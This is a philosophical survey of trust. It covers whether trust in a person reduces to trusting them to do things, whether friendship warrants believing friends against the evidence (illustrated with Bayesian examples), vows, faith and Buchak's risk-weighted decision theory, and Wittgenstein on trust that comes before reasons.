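Faulkner accepts that "I trust him" is sometimes shorthand. A woman who says this to explain why she left her diary on the desk may only mean that she trusts her partner not to read it. But he thinks the words more often describe her attitude to her partner, and that no list of tasks captures this attitude. "A trusts B to do X" describes both an act (relying on B) and the attitude behind it. Faulkner concludes that the attitude is basic.

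Faulkner argues that being trustworthy doesn't always mean doing what people trust you to do. Suppose a man needs a friend's car for a scheme that will do him no good. He trusts her to lend it, and she sensibly refuses. Faulkner thinks she did the trustworthy thing, and quotes the Danish theologian Knud Løgstrup, who said that trust makes "a demand for love, not for indulgence". A man who simply trusts his friend expects her to do right by him, whatever that involves.

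Faulkner makes a similar point about an example of Hawley's, in which her colleagues plan to buy her champagne. They would not want her to trust them to buy it, because they mean it as a treat. Faulkner thinks they would object to the suggestion that not buying it would make them untrustworthy, but would be happy for her to trust them in general. He also notes that infants seem to trust their mothers before they can think about anyone's commitments, and that distrust doesn't seem to have a three-place form.

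Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton, in *Trust as a Two-Place Relation* (2017), compare trust to love and friendship, noting that nobody loves a person *to do* something. They also observe that "I rely on you" sounds unfinished, but "I trust you" does not. In their view, trust is more a matter of being prepared to give someone power or control than of being vulnerable because one doesn't know what that person will do.

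The evidence from language is weak. "I've eaten" doesn't sound unfinished either, and people do trust each other to do things, which makes trust unlike love. Holton gave a better argument in 1994, in a passage Kirton quotes. If two people trust each other in various ways over time and neither betrays the other, they become more willing to trust each other in new ways. Suppose the police ring a woman at three in the morning because her brother has had an accident, and she asks a friend to sit with her children. She has never thought about whether she trusts the friend to do this, and she doesn't need to now. It is hard to see how this task could already have been on a list of things she trusted the friend to do.

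### Deriving trust in a person from trust to do things

Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, replies that nothing in Faulkner's paper prevents us from explaining trust in a person by what we trust him to do. He first denies that "A trusts B to do X" describes an act of reliance. Noonan might trust a shopkeeper to deliver reliably but never buy from him, because the shop sells nothing he wants. Or suppose Noonan is throwing a party and his friend Tom offers to buy the drinks. Noonan doesn't need him to, but he accepts because Tom is in a fragile state and a refusal would hurt him. If Tom then failed to buy them, Noonan would be disappointed *in* him, not merely disappointed, even though he was never relying on him.

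These examples seem to succeed. They suggest that trusting someone to do something can consist of believing that he has a commitment to do it and that he will meet the commitment because he recognises it. This pair of beliefs is as much an attitude as anything Faulkner describes.

Noonan then argues that the context determines which tasks matter. When he says he trusts his son, he means he trusts him to do a significant range of things for the good of the family, such as giving his father a lift. Once we know everything he trusts his son to do, and the context in which he says it, there is no further fact about whether he trusts his son. Similarly, he argues that a father who refuses his wayward teenager the car keys is keeping the commitment fathers have not to help their sons put themselves in danger.

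Faulkner also claims that people rarely trust others *not* to do things. He thinks a man who trusted his wife not to have an affair would make her notice that he doesn't take her fidelity for granted. Noonan calls this "a terrible argument". Noonan says he trusts his own wife not to have an affair, and he rightly points out that the trouble would come from announcing this trust, not from having it.

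But even if the list of tasks settles whether one person trusts another, it might not explain why. A doctor could tell from a patient's symptoms and test results that he had measles, but the measles causes the symptoms. Faulkner's main claim is about explanation. The woman with the injured brother trusts her friend with her children, and would trust him with a hundred other things she has never considered, apparently because of what she thinks of *him*. The lawyer's client, by contrast, may trust her only because she has done several particular things well. It seems likely that trusting a person can lead to trusting them to do particular things, and vice versa, and neither Faulkner nor Noonan gives a good reason to think that one must always come first.

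### Acting through trust

Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, thinks that trust basically involves an action by the trustor, rather than by the person trusted: A does something *through trust in* B. People believe things through trust in a witness, follow advice through trust in an adviser and make plans through trust in a promise. Sometimes they need only stop worrying, as when a friend says she will plan the picnic and a person who trusts her can rest assured that she will.

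On this view, trust gives the trustor a reason he would not otherwise have. His reason for merely relying on someone usually comes from her track record, but when he accepts her assurance, he takes himself to have a reason that also depends on her being responsive to his needs. Hinchman compares this to the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between two kinds of meaning. Clouds mean rain whether or not anyone intends them to, whereas a speaker intends her listener to respond partly because he recognises what she intends. The trustor does not need evidence that she is reliable, but he would stop relying on her if he found evidence that she wasn't.

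Hinchman supports his view by distinguishing between disappointing trust and betraying it. He says that a trustee *disappoints* trust whenever she doesn't do what the trustor trusted her to do. Suppose a man has an interview in another city, and his sister promises to ring him at five so that he can catch the train. At midnight she learns that the interviewers have cancelled, so she lets him sleep. She has disappointed his trust in Hinchman's sense, but she hasn't betrayed it. If she had rung at five anyway, just because she had promised to, she would have done what he trusted her to do, but he could fairly complain that she had missed the point.

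Defenders of the three-place view can say that he trusted her to ring only if the interview was going ahead. But he would also have wanted her not to ring if the trains were on strike, or if he had been taken to hospital, and nobody could list all such conditions. The only short way to complete the description is to say that he trusted his sister to do whatever would serve the purpose of the promise, which sounds very much like simply trusting her.

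This seems to be the best argument that trusting a person is more than trusting them to do a list of things. It also shows that trust can be open-ended even when its scope is narrow. The man leaves it to his sister to judge what the promise requires, but the promise concerns only his interview.

Hinchman's formula is less convincing where nobody has given an assurance. He thinks promises are the purest case of inviting trust, whereas Baier thought they were a peculiar one. Spouses and old friends take many things for granted that neither has ever promised. If a husband promised his wife that he wouldn't read her diary, she might wonder why he had brought it up.

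### Being trusted

Most philosophers look at trust from the trustor's side, but Hertzberg, in *On Being Trusted*, suggests starting with the person who is trusted. He recalls a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950). Pedro, a boy from a brutal street gang in Mexico City, has been sent to a reform school. The principal hands him 50 pesos to take somewhere and tells him how important it is not to lose the money. Nothing prevents Pedro from running off with it, but he takes the errand seriously. Outside the gates, a member of his old gang attacks him and steals the money, and he is too ashamed to go back.

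If the principal had dropped the note by accident, Pedro might well have pocketed it. Hertzberg asks why it makes such a difference that the principal trusted him. Pedro would hardly have been moved by a calculation that he was likely to come back, and might even have enjoyed proving it wrong. What moved him was that a man with every reason to doubt him treated him as someone who could honour trust or betray it. (Hertzberg accepts that the principal's trust was really therapeutic, but Pedro thought it was genuine.)

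Hertzberg concludes that the weaker the trustor's outside reasons are, the more his trust obliges the trustee. This seems too strong. A woman whose friend trusts her because she has been honest with him for thirty years is surely no less obliged than Pedro. Hertzberg makes an exception for grounds that the trustee has intentionally provided by her words or actions, but this woman may never have intended her honesty as a reason for anyone to trust her.

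His change of perspective is still useful, because it separates what trust is directed at from how much it covers. Pedro felt that the principal was trusting *him*, but the trust covered only one errand and 50 pesos. Hertzberg says much the same about strangers. When someone asks a passer-by for directions, she trusts him as an individual, but only for such things as telling her the right way and not bumping into her on purpose. So trust in a person does not have to be broad.

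### The friend who can't fly a plane

A woman might say that she trusts her oldest friend, Ruth, completely, yet not let Ruth fly her to Spain or mend her boiler. Kirton argues that limits like these need not involve any distrust. He adds that if two friends disagree about whether an embarrassing incident happened two years ago or three, neither has to think the other is lying. H. J. N. Horsburgh took the expression "I'd trust him with my life" to imply absolute confidence in the other person's *good faith*, and didn't mention the person's abilities.

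The woman's trust in Ruth's will could therefore be total in scope even though her trust in Ruth's skill is not. It would be total if she did not think Ruth might knowingly wrong her in any part of her life. In a sense it even covers the plane, because she trusts Ruth not to offer to fly it. Spouses who call their trust total could reasonably mean this.

The distinction also affects how trust should respond to failure, because failing at a very easy task may be strong evidence that someone didn't care, while failing at a hard one is evidence about their skill. Suppose the woman is 99.9% sure that Ruth cares enough to do her best. Suppose also that Ruth is certain to fail if she doesn't care. If Ruth fails to mend the boiler, which she would manage half the time if she cared, the probability that she didn't care rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. If she instead fails to post an important letter,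 which she would manage 999 times out of 1,000 if she cared, that probability rises to about 50%.

Doubts about someone's skill at one task also tend not to spread to other tasks. D'Cruz observes that a homeowner might distrust a workman with wiring but not with plumbing. The doubt spreads if the homeowner suspects that the workman doesn't know the limits of his own competence, and spreads much further if he thinks the workman takes on dangerous work because he doesn't care what happens to his customers. D'Cruz also imagines a newly qualified lawyer who asks to represent his uncle in a difficult case. The uncle is sure of his nephew's devotion but declines because the nephew is inexperienced. This needn't be distrust, but it could become distrust if the uncle thinks that a lawyer has a duty to know when a case is beyond him.

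Trust in someone's will can have limits. People say they would trust a man with their life but not with their wallet, and this is consistent because he might risk drowning to save a friend but never repay a loan. The domains in *Trust within Limits* describe their attitude toward him better than simple trust or distrust would, but they don't explain why friends who doubt his honesty with money might also question his honesty in general.

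Other apparent limits on trust are compatible with trusting someone completely. If Ruth's daughter and her friend both fell into a river, Ruth would rescue her daughter first. Her friend could know this and still trust Ruth completely, because Ruth would not be betraying her. Hertzberg holds that someone who has a just reason for not doing what the person trusting them expected has not betrayed that person. Total trust in Ruth's will requires only that Ruth would never wrong her friend, even if she sometimes put others first.

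### Whether trust in a person comes in degrees

Each view allows trust in a person to vary, but in a different way. None of these philosophers sets out a full theory of degrees of trust, so the table shows what their views seem to imply.

| View | What can vary | When trust in a person is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Noonan | How many tasks it covers, and how sure the trustor is about each | When it covers every task that matters in the context |
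| Faulkner | How much the trustor takes for granted | When she takes it for granted that the trustee will do right by her |
| Domenicucci and Holton | How much power she is prepared to give | When there is no power she would hold back |
| Hinchman | How much she would do on the trustee's word | When she would do anything on his word |
| Hertzberg | How badly damaged the relationship is | When it is undamaged |

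On Noonan's view, complete trust is quite common. A man being sued may trust his lawyer completely when the conversation is about the lawsuit, and hardly at all when it is about childcare. There may also be no answer to which of two people he trusts more. If he trusts his sister with secrets but not money, and his brother with money but not secrets, he doesn't trust either of them with everything he trusts the other with.

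Faulkner says that someone who stops presuming another's goodwill is left with distrust. This need not make trust all-or-nothing, because a person makes many such presumptions and can lose them one at a time. A wife who catches her husband reading her diary may still take his fidelity for granted.

Hertzberg describes trust as the conviction that a relationship is undamaged. A relationship can be more or less damaged, but it can't be better than undamaged. This may explain why people say they trust someone completely without seeming to have measured anything. It also means that a tourist could trust a stranger who gives her directions as completely as she trusts her husband, although she would not leave her passport with the stranger.

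## Trusting friends and loved ones against the evidence

Trust between old friends is hardest to maintain when someone accuses one of them of something serious. A tourist who learns that the man giving her directions is a known liar will ask someone else. But a woman who hears that her oldest friend has stolen from a charity may refuse to believe it, and many people would think less of her if she accepted the story at once. Some philosophers conclude that close relationships call for trust that resists evidence. Others think a good friend can do everything friendship requires and still believe what the evidence supports.

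### The accused friend

Judith Baker (1987) describes trusting a friend whom someone has accused of a crime. Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, quotes her as saying that what others regard as evidence against the friend "isn't considered by me as evidence at all". She doesn't ignore the facts, but she believes there is an explanation that will clear everything up. She thinks this belief can be rational even when the evidence against her friend is strong.

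Suppose £500 is missing from the charity's cash box, and the friend had the only known key. A trusting woman might admit that this looks bad but think it more likely that someone had made a copy. She would then be treating the key as evidence but giving more weight to what she knows about her friend. Baker seems to mean something stronger, that the key doesn't count against her friend in the first place. This is risky, because if the friend also paid off a £500 debt that week and lied about where she had been, a woman who dismissed each fact as it came up would never notice how bad they look together.

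Karen Jones explains how trust could have this effect. She describes trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, which colours how the trustor sees that person. When a friend cancels dinner for the third time, someone who trusts her supposes that her child is sick, and it may not occur to him that she is avoiding him. Jones compares this to wearing blinkers, because the trustor overlooks some explanations of what people do. He may be fooled as a result, so she thinks trust needs a justification.

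Lagerspetz and Hertzberg, in *Trust in Wittgenstein*, reply by replacing "trust" with "distrust" in Jones's description. The description still fits, since a jealous husband also sees only some of the explanations for a cancelled dinner. Jones accepts that distrust can distort people's reasoning too. But Lagerspetz and Hertzberg add that if a friend is in fact trustworthy, a person who trusts her is being realistic rather than optimistic. That is true, but it doesn't help much once someone has accused her, because her friends then have to work out whether she is trustworthy.

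### The dinner guest and the family silver

Lagerspetz and Hertzberg also argue, more ambitiously, that merely treating a friend's wrongdoing as a real possibility is already a form of distrust. Suppose a man invites a good friend to dinner, and someone asks whether he trusts the friend not to pocket the family silver. He would probably ask what the questioner meant, and whether there was something he ought to know, rather than answer "Of course!" Saying "I trust him not to steal from me" suggests that he might. They conclude that thinking certain things possible for someone is an expression of distrust, not the reason for it.

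On this view, Baier was wrong to describe trust as accepting vulnerability to another person. The host doesn't think he is giving his friend an opportunity to steal. Even if the friend were a locksmith, the host wouldn't think he was giving him such an opportunity by not fitting better locks. A police officer investigating a theft would say that the host had turned his back on the silver, but that is the officer's perspective. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg say that philosophers who define trust as risk-taking end up describing "a kind of cheerful suspiciousness".

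They are right that the host's trust consists partly in not thinking about the silver. But he can think that a theft is possible in different ways. If a statistician asked him how many dinner guests steal from their hosts, he could say "perhaps one in a million" and admit that his friend was a dinner guest. That wouldn't show any distrust, but he would begin to distrust his friend if he counted the silver after dinner.

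Lagerspetz and Hertzberg also deny that risks exist independently of people's reasons for talking about them. They think that to call a risk "objective" is to say that someone ought to have considered it. This is hard to accept, because if the friend had secretly lost £30,000 at cards and come to dinner intending to steal, the silver was in danger all evening, even though nobody else at the table had reason to worry.

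Even if we accept their argument, having no suspicions is different from being closed to evidence. Imagine two hosts who have never wondered about their guests. The next morning, each gets a phone call from his guest's wife, who has found the forks in her husband's coat. One host believes her, while the other decides that she must have put them there herself. The argument about the silver supports both hosts equally before the call, when nobody could have told them apart, but it doesn't support the second host afterwards. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg seem to agree, since they say that trust can be misplaced and that a friend's honesty becomes a sensible topic once there are reasons for suspicion.

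### Whether friendship requires biased belief

Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud independently made a more direct challenge to the idea that trust should follow the evidence. They argued that being a good friend can require forming beliefs in ways that are unjustified by ordinary standards.

*Friendship and belief* (Keller 2007) begins with an episode of the sitcom *Friends*. Joey and Chandler are driving to Las Vegas, where Joey has an acting job. They play a game in which Chandler has to answer questions without thinking, and Joey asks whether the job will be his big break. Chandler says no, and Joey throws him out of the car. The point of the game was to blurt out things people wouldn't normally say, so Joey can hardly object that Chandler said it. Keller thinks Joey feels betrayed because Chandler *believes* it. A really good friend would have been more hopeful, regardless of the evidence.

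In another of Keller's examples, Rebecca is going to read her poems at a café where her friend Eric has heard a lot of bad poetry. If a stranger were reading, Eric would expect the poems to be awful. Keller thinks Eric shouldn't expect this of Rebecca's poems and should listen for what is good in them, so that he is more likely to think well of them.

Stroud's main example is about a friend's character. Someone says that your friend Sam slept with a woman and never returned her calls, knowing that he was breaking her heart. Stroud thinks a good friend will question this story more closely than one about a stranger, and will look for a kinder interpretation of whatever can't be denied. As Stroud jokes, "we become spin doctors" for our friends. She suggests that rational people may not always have to be impartial, so she does not conclude that good friends are irrational.

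Neither Keller nor Stroud thinks friends should ignore the evidence altogether. Eric may still decide that Rebecca's poems are no good. The bias they describe is mild, but they don't consider it accidental. *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013) points out that almost any commitment could occasionally require someone to believe something unreasonable, for instance if a villain threatened a man's family unless he took a pill that caused hallucinations. Keller and Stroud think friendship conflicts with good reasoning much more often than this.

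One of their arguments is that biased beliefs are good for friends. Keller compares a friend to a coach who treats your failures as temporary and your successes as signs of things to come. Stroud cites psychological studies of "positive illusions", which found that people were happier in their relationships if they saw their partners in a flattering light. But *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* points out that the psychologists had no independent measure of what the partners were like, so they used the partners' ratings of themselves. If a man gives himself 9 out of 9 for honesty and his wife gives him 6, she counts as having a negative illusion, even if he is a liar. If a bullied woman thinks she has no talent and her friends correctly think she has a lot, they count as having a positive illusion. So the studies don't show that happy couples are wrong about each other.

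Stroud also argues that friendship is a commitment to another person's merits, which a friend brings to each new situation instead of reconsidering it based on what she hears. Both philosophers rely on the intuition that something is wrong with a friend who judges you exactly as a detached observer would. *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* answers that beliefs differ from other attitudes because they are supposed to represent how things are. If a woman believes that Sam behaved well and he didn't, she is wrong, whereas if she had only hoped so, she would be disappointed but not mistaken.

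The paper also argues that much of what looks like bias is only a difference in attention. A whisky drinker and a beer drinker in the same pub will form different beliefs about what is behind the bar, and both sets of beliefs may be true. Eric may likewise notice a clever metaphor in Rebecca's poem that he would have missed in a stranger's. This seems right only up to a point. If Eric would have noticed five strengths and five faults in a stranger's poem but notices ten strengths and no faults in Rebecca's, his overall verdict will probably be too kind. He can avoid this by remembering that he was listening for strengths.

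In *Partiality and prejudice in trusting*, Hawley (2014) asks whether friendship gives people reasons to trust that go beyond or against their evidence. She notes that people reasonably trust different friends to different degrees and about different things. A man can love a friend who is always late and still tell her that the film starts half an hour earlier than it does. If friendship required him to believe her promises to be on time, he would be a bad friend, but most people would say only that he knows her well.

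Other critics think that biased belief gives friends less than they want. Crawford (2019) argues in *Believing the best* that being a good friend involves attitudes that respond to what one's friend is really like. If Eric would have admired anything Rebecca read out, his admiration has little to do with her. *Epistemic Partialism and Taking Our Friends Seriously* (2024) proposes that friends should take each other seriously instead of being biased in each other's favour. For Eric, this might mean reading the poems twice and asking Rebecca what she was trying to do before he makes up his mind.

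Keller (2018) has an answer to Crawford. In *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, he says that critics have too noble an idea of friendship. Friends help each other cope with not being fully virtuous, and someone who can't bear the truth about her poems may need a friend who doesn't see it. He claims only that some perfectly good friendships are like this. That is plausible for poems and acting jobs, where a little false hope may do no harm. It is much less plausible for Sam, because friends who give him the benefit of the doubt have to doubt the woman who says he hurt her. Warman argues that bias towards friends can lead people to treat others unjustly by giving their word too little weight. He also worries that, because people tend to befriend people like themselves, those they disbelieve may often be of another race or sex.

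### What friends know about each other

A simpler explanation is that people disbelieve stories about their friends because they have more evidence than anyone else. Suppose the three facts about the cash box are independent, and each is 20 times more likely if the friend stole the money than if she didn't. Before hearing them, a colleague who barely knows her thinks there is a 25% chance she took it. A woman who has known her for thirty years, and has seen her return lost wallets and undercharge her own customers, puts the chance at 0.1%. Both then revise their estimates by Bayes' theorem.

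| Evidence so far | Colleague's probability of guilt | Old friend's probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.1% |
| She had the only known key | 87% | 2% |
| She also paid off a £500 debt | 99.3% | 29% |
| She also lied about where she was | Over 99.9% | 89% |

The old friend still thinks the accused woman is probably innocent when the colleague is nearly sure she is a thief. Neither is biased, because both treat each new fact in the same way, though the colleague may see the old friend's view as blind loyalty. After the third fact, however, the old friend should also think that her friend probably did it. She should also ask how much her thirty years of evidence tell her about this case, since someone can be generous to her friends and still steal from a charity.

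Some philosophers would raise the standard of proof instead. Wrongly believing that a friend is a thief can do great harm, so perhaps nobody should believe it on evidence that would be enough to condemn a stranger. If the old friend needs to be 95% sure before believing it, she can be 89% sure and still not believe that her friend is a thief. But this only entitles her to suspend judgement. She would need a different argument to justify believing that her friend was innocent.

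Faulkner (2018) tries to supply one in *Giving the Benefit of the Doubt*. He imagines that your estranged partner has been stabbed with what looks like your kitchen knife. You found your partner dying, your fingerprints are on the knife, and you had a motive. But you are innocent, and you tell your friend so. Faulkner stipulates that the evidence, weighed impartially, still points to your guilt, even given everything your friend knows about you. If your friend had equally strong evidence that a thermometer was broken, he would have to ignore its reading. But Faulkner thinks your friend can still reasonably believe you. He even thinks your friend could come to *know* that you are innocent, because you know it and your friend has trusted you.

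The case is persuasive partly because Faulkner tells us you are innocent, which your friend doesn't know. Suppose 100 people face evidence this strong, 80 of them are guilty, and each tells his closest friend that he didn't do it. If every friend believes what he hears, 80 will be wrong. The other 20 will have true beliefs, and Faulkner may say they have learned the truth from someone who knows it. But the 80 also listened to someone who knew the truth, and who lied about it. If the 20 could hear a difference between an honest denial and a lie, that would be further evidence, and Faulkner has stipulated that the evidence points to guilt. If they couldn't, it is hard to see why their trust was more reasonable than that of the 80.

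### Loyalty in what friends do

Perhaps friendship governs what people do and how they investigate, but not what they believe. Soter takes a middle position in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, arguing that we owe our friends acceptance rather than belief. In Soter's sense, accepting that a friend is innocent involves stopping one's contrary belief from guiding one's thoughts and actions as it normally would. This is like controlling anger, where a person may still feel angry but doesn't dwell on it or act on it. The old friend may think the accused woman is probably guilty, but she doesn't keep going over the evidence, treat the woman coldly or start locking up her own handbag.

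Soter's view doesn't require anyone to believe something because doing so would be kind, which most philosophers think is impossible. Soter also argues that it avoids the charge of insincerity. But as Hieronymi's example of an accused friend suggested, people who protest their innocence want their friends to believe them, and Soter's view doesn't guarantee that they will. An innocent woman might still be hurt to find out that her friend believed she was guilty and was controlling that belief. Her friend can't always spare her this, because the friend sometimes knows that the evidence against her is strong.

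Friends can also be loyal in how they look for evidence. The police may stop investigating once they have a good suspect, so an innocent suspect needs someone who will keep looking. Suppose the old friend has heard about the key and the debt, but not the lie, and puts the probability of guilt at 29%. She spends a week searching for someone who saw the accused woman elsewhere that night. If the woman is innocent, the chance of finding such a witness is 60%. If she is guilty, the chance is only 5%, because the witness would have to be mistaken or lying. The probability of guilt falls to about 3% if the friend finds a witness and rises to about 49% if she finds nobody.

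So a loyal search can still be honest. She looked only for evidence that would help, which a detective perhaps shouldn't do, but if she finds none, she has to take that into account. She would be cheating if she asked one possible witness after another until somebody said what she wanted to hear, and then ignored the others.

### Believing a vow when half of such vows fail

Nobody can now change whether the accused woman took the money, but trust often concerns what someone is going to do. Berislav Marušić thinks this difference matters a great deal. Faulkner discusses his view at length because it offers a defence of trusting people against the evidence.

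Suppose half of all couples who vow to stay married for life eventually divorce, and a bride knows this. If she thinks she has only a 50% chance of keeping her vow, it is hard to see how she can make it sincerely. But if she believes she will keep it, she seems to be ignoring the evidence.

Marušić argues that she should answer the question by deciding what to do, rather than by making a forecast, because whether she stays married is at least partly up to her. Her reasons are practical, such as that she loves the man and wants to grow old with him. If these reasons are good enough for her to decide to stay, they also support her belief that she will. If she looked up the divorce rate instead, she would be treating her future as something that merely happens to her, which Marušić calls bad faith.

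The groom, unlike the bride, can't decide for her whether she will stay, but Marušić thinks he can take her at her word. He can regard her vow as *her answer* to that question and accept it as his own. An observer may treat the vow as one more piece of evidence and think the chances are even, but if the groom does the same, he has declined to trust her.

Marušić accepts that people can't ignore their past. One of his examples is a woman who decides to give up smoking after failing before. She should take her earlier failures seriously, but as practical problems. If she always starts again at parties, she has a reason to avoid them for a while. Similarly, a couple who know that money quarrels end many marriages have a reason to agree on a budget.

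Marušić is clearly right that a bride who assigned a probability to her own fidelity would misunderstand what she was doing. But if 1,000 couples make the same vow, 500 will break it, and nearly all of those 500 had good reasons to keep it and fully intended to. According to Faulkner, Marušić holds that practical reasons can justify a belief like the bride's belief that she will be faithful, because they make it likely to be true. If so, the divorce rate matters after all, since it shows how often people with such reasons fail to act on them.

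The groom does know more than the divorce rate. Suppose only 20% of couples divorce after coming through a long illness together, as these two have. He then has good evidence that she will stay. His trust may also make her more likely to stay, because a wife may find it harder to stay with a man who is always waiting for her to leave. But if his trust raised the chance from 50% to 70%, there would still be a 30% chance that she leaves. He can live with her as someone who has given him her word, without bringing up that risk in daily life. It would still be sensible for the couple to make sure that either of them could live on one income.

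Marušić concedes that when there is a significant chance that what someone tells you is false, you can't *know* it on the basis of her word, even if it is rational to trust her. So the groom may reasonably believe his bride without knowing that she will stay. It is also hard to extend the defence to the accused friend, because she can't now decide whether she took the money last Tuesday in the way she could decide whether to keep a promise.

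### Faith

Faith is the best candidate for trust that is properly total. People speak of keeping faith with a friend or spouse as well as with God, and they often admire those who keep it when things look bad.

In 2012, Lara Buchak proposed that having faith in a claim means being willing to take a risk on its truth without first looking for more evidence, and preferring to do so. A person can have faith in this sense without being more confident than their evidence allows.

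It is not obvious that such a preference can be rational. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at more evidence before deciding. (Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person deciding.) The proof assumes that looking does nothing except inform her, and that she will respond sensibly to what she finds.

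Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving her job to open a shop with a friend. The shop is worth 10 to her if he is reliable and 0 if he isn't, and staying in her job is worth 7. She is 90% sure of him, so the shop has an expected utility of 9. She could also read a report by his last employer. Bad reports go to 10% of reliable people and 50% of unreliable people. A bad report would lower her confidence in him to about 64%, so the shop's expected utility would fall to about 6.4 and she would keep her job. Planning to read the report before she decides raises her expected utility from 9 to 9.08. If her job were worth only 5, she would open the shop whatever the report said, so reading it would neither help nor harm her. She can always read the evidence and then do what she would have done anyway.

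Buchak points out that looking for more evidence often has drawbacks. The lease on the shop may be available only today, or the friend may be hurt that she asked for a report. In such cases, someone who maximises expected utility can rationally go ahead without looking.

Her more controversial claim is that declining evidence can be rational even when it is free. She thinks expected utility theory is too strict about risk, and that a reasonable person may give extra weight to how badly things could go. One simple way is to start with the value of the worst possible outcome, then add each possible improvement multiplied by the *square* of the probability of doing at least that well. If the job is worth 5, opening the shop at once is now worth 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. A bad report would reduce the shop's value to about 4.1, so the prospective owner would stay in her job. If she plans to read the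 report first, she has a 95% chance of getting at least 5 and an 81% chance of getting 10. That plan is worth 0.95² × 5 + 0.81² × 5, or about 7.8, so by her own standards she does better to open the shop without reading the report.

The reason is that the report might mislead her. There is a 9% chance that it will scare her away from a reliable friend, and only a 5% chance that it will save her from an unreliable one. This also explains why Buchak defends declining evidence only in certain conditions. The woman must already be fairly confident, since at 60% she wouldn't open the shop at all. The evidence must also be inconclusive. If the report were never wrong, reading it first would be worth about 9, so she should read it.

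Many decision theorists would reply that the example counts against this way of weighing risk. The woman avoids the report because she expects it would lead her to stay in her job, even though that would be a reasonable response by her own standards. Still, Buchak has shown that someone can stop looking for evidence without being careless or deceiving herself. This defense is fairly limited, though, because the woman's trust is total only in that she has stopped checking. She accepts that her friend may let her down, and she has already considered the evidence she has.

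Faulkner (2023), in *On the Nature of Faith and its Relation to Trust and Belief*, describes a kind of faith that resists evidence much more strongly. On his account, a person has faith that someone will do something if she accepts that he will, evidence against it doesn't ordinarily undermine her acceptance, and her acceptance expresses her desire that he will. Acceptance can be weaker than belief. In an example Faulkner takes from Daniel Howard-Snyder, a stockbroker has faith that the market will recover although he is unsure it will.

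Faulkner distinguishes faith from trust with the example of a mother whose son is addicted to drugs and has stolen from her purse. After the first theft, she can reasonably give him the benefit of the doubt and go on trusting him around her purse. But after enough thefts she ought to believe that he will steal again, and then she ought not to trust him. In Faulkner's view, she can still have faith in her son however strong the evidence against him, and this may be admirable. She would be wrong to keep her faith only if it harmed her, for instance because he had become abusive.

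This faith also differs from Buchak's because it doesn't require taking a risk. A father can have faith that his grown-up daughter will do well in her career, even if none of his plans depend on it. If she fails, he will be disappointed but has no reason to resent her, because she didn't owe him success. Faulkner compares faith to love, which people can offer but can't demand.

This is partly right, but it supports ignoring evidence less than it seems to. Faulkner says that nobody can have faith that something will happen while believing that it won't. So if the mother comes to believe that her son will steal tonight, she can't have faith that he won't. She can have faith only that he will reform eventually, and since that may take decades, no number of thefts could refute it. Her faith survives partly because it has become so vague. Faulkner also mentions Abraham, who accepted God's promise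 of a son although he was a hundred years old and his wife was ninety. But if Abraham had good reason to think that God had spoken to him, he had excellent evidence that he would have a son.

### Doubting slowly, never doubting, and staying loyal

People who say that friends should trust each other against the evidence may mean that friends should be slower to doubt each other than strangers are. This is usually reasonable, because friends know more about each other and have more to lose from a mistake, and it doesn't require them to ignore any evidence. In the charity case, the old friend was slower to doubt than the colleague, but she did doubt after the third fact.

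Others may mean that a true friend never doubts. This is often true of good friends who have never had any reason to doubt, like the host who didn't think about his silver. It is much harder to defend as a rule for what to believe when there are such reasons. The rule would require the same loyalty to guilty friends as to innocent ones, which a dishonest friend could easily exploit, and Sam's accuser could never persuade his friends, whatever evidence she had.

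The remaining possibility is that friends should stay loyal even after they have begun to doubt. Someone who thinks her friend probably took the £500 can still find her a lawyer, look after her children during the trial and visit her in prison. But she shouldn't claim to believe her friend or put her in charge of another cash box. She can't work out from the evidence how long to stay loyal. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg imagine someone who refuses to give up on people who repeatedly deceive her. They say that some of us would think her stupid or self-deceived, others would admire her strength, and both reactions make sense.

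## Trust that comes before reasons

The old friend could weigh the evidence about the missing £500 only because she already knew what keys are for, what it means to owe money, and how lying differs from misremembering. She learned most of this from other people when she was too young to ask whether they were reliable. Some philosophers conclude that trust which follows the evidence depends on earlier trust that nobody checked against evidence.

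Their argument has four steps:

1. To judge whether someone is trustworthy, a person needs a language for describing what he has said and done, and methods for comparing it with the facts.
2. She learns her language and most of her methods from other people.
3. She can't check these first teachers before she learns from them, because she would need the very things they are teaching her.
4. So she must begin by accepting what some people tell and show her, without having weighed any evidence about them.

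Suppose a father holds up a cup and says "cup" to his one-year-old daughter. She can't check the word in a dictionary or with her grandmother, because she would first have to understand what they say. She can't even suspect him of using the wrong word, since she doesn't yet know the right one.

Baier thought that infants must be able to trust from birth. *'Trust is Basic'* (Stern, 2017) quotes her as saying that they arrive with "some ur-confidence in what supports them". They don't have to choose to keep it, and it lasts until something shakes or destroys it. In *On the Attitude of Trust* (1988), Lars Hertzberg compared relying on someone to looking down at him, because the person relying still judges what the other does. Someone who trusts looks up, and learns from the other person what the world is like. On this account, the café owner who counted the baker's broken promises was looking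 down, and the child with the cup is looking up.

However, children start to judge their teachers quite early. In experiments that Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris published in 2005, children heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The two adults then gave different names to an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds tended to believe the adult who had been right before, but three-year-olds did not. The four-year-olds could recognize the inaccurate adult only because someone had already taught them the familiar names, as the argument implies. But they were already keeping a rough record of each adult's accuracy before they started school, so wholly unmeasured trust may not last long.

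### Wittgenstein's hinges

The best-known source for the argument is a set of notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote shortly before his death in 1951, which his editors later published as *On Certainty*. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who had tried to answer sceptics by listing things he said he knew for certain, such as that he had two hands and that the earth had existed for many years before he was born. Wittgenstein agreed that nobody seriously doubts such things, but he thought Moore's claim to *know* them was misleading, because it suggested that Moore had investigated and found good evidence.

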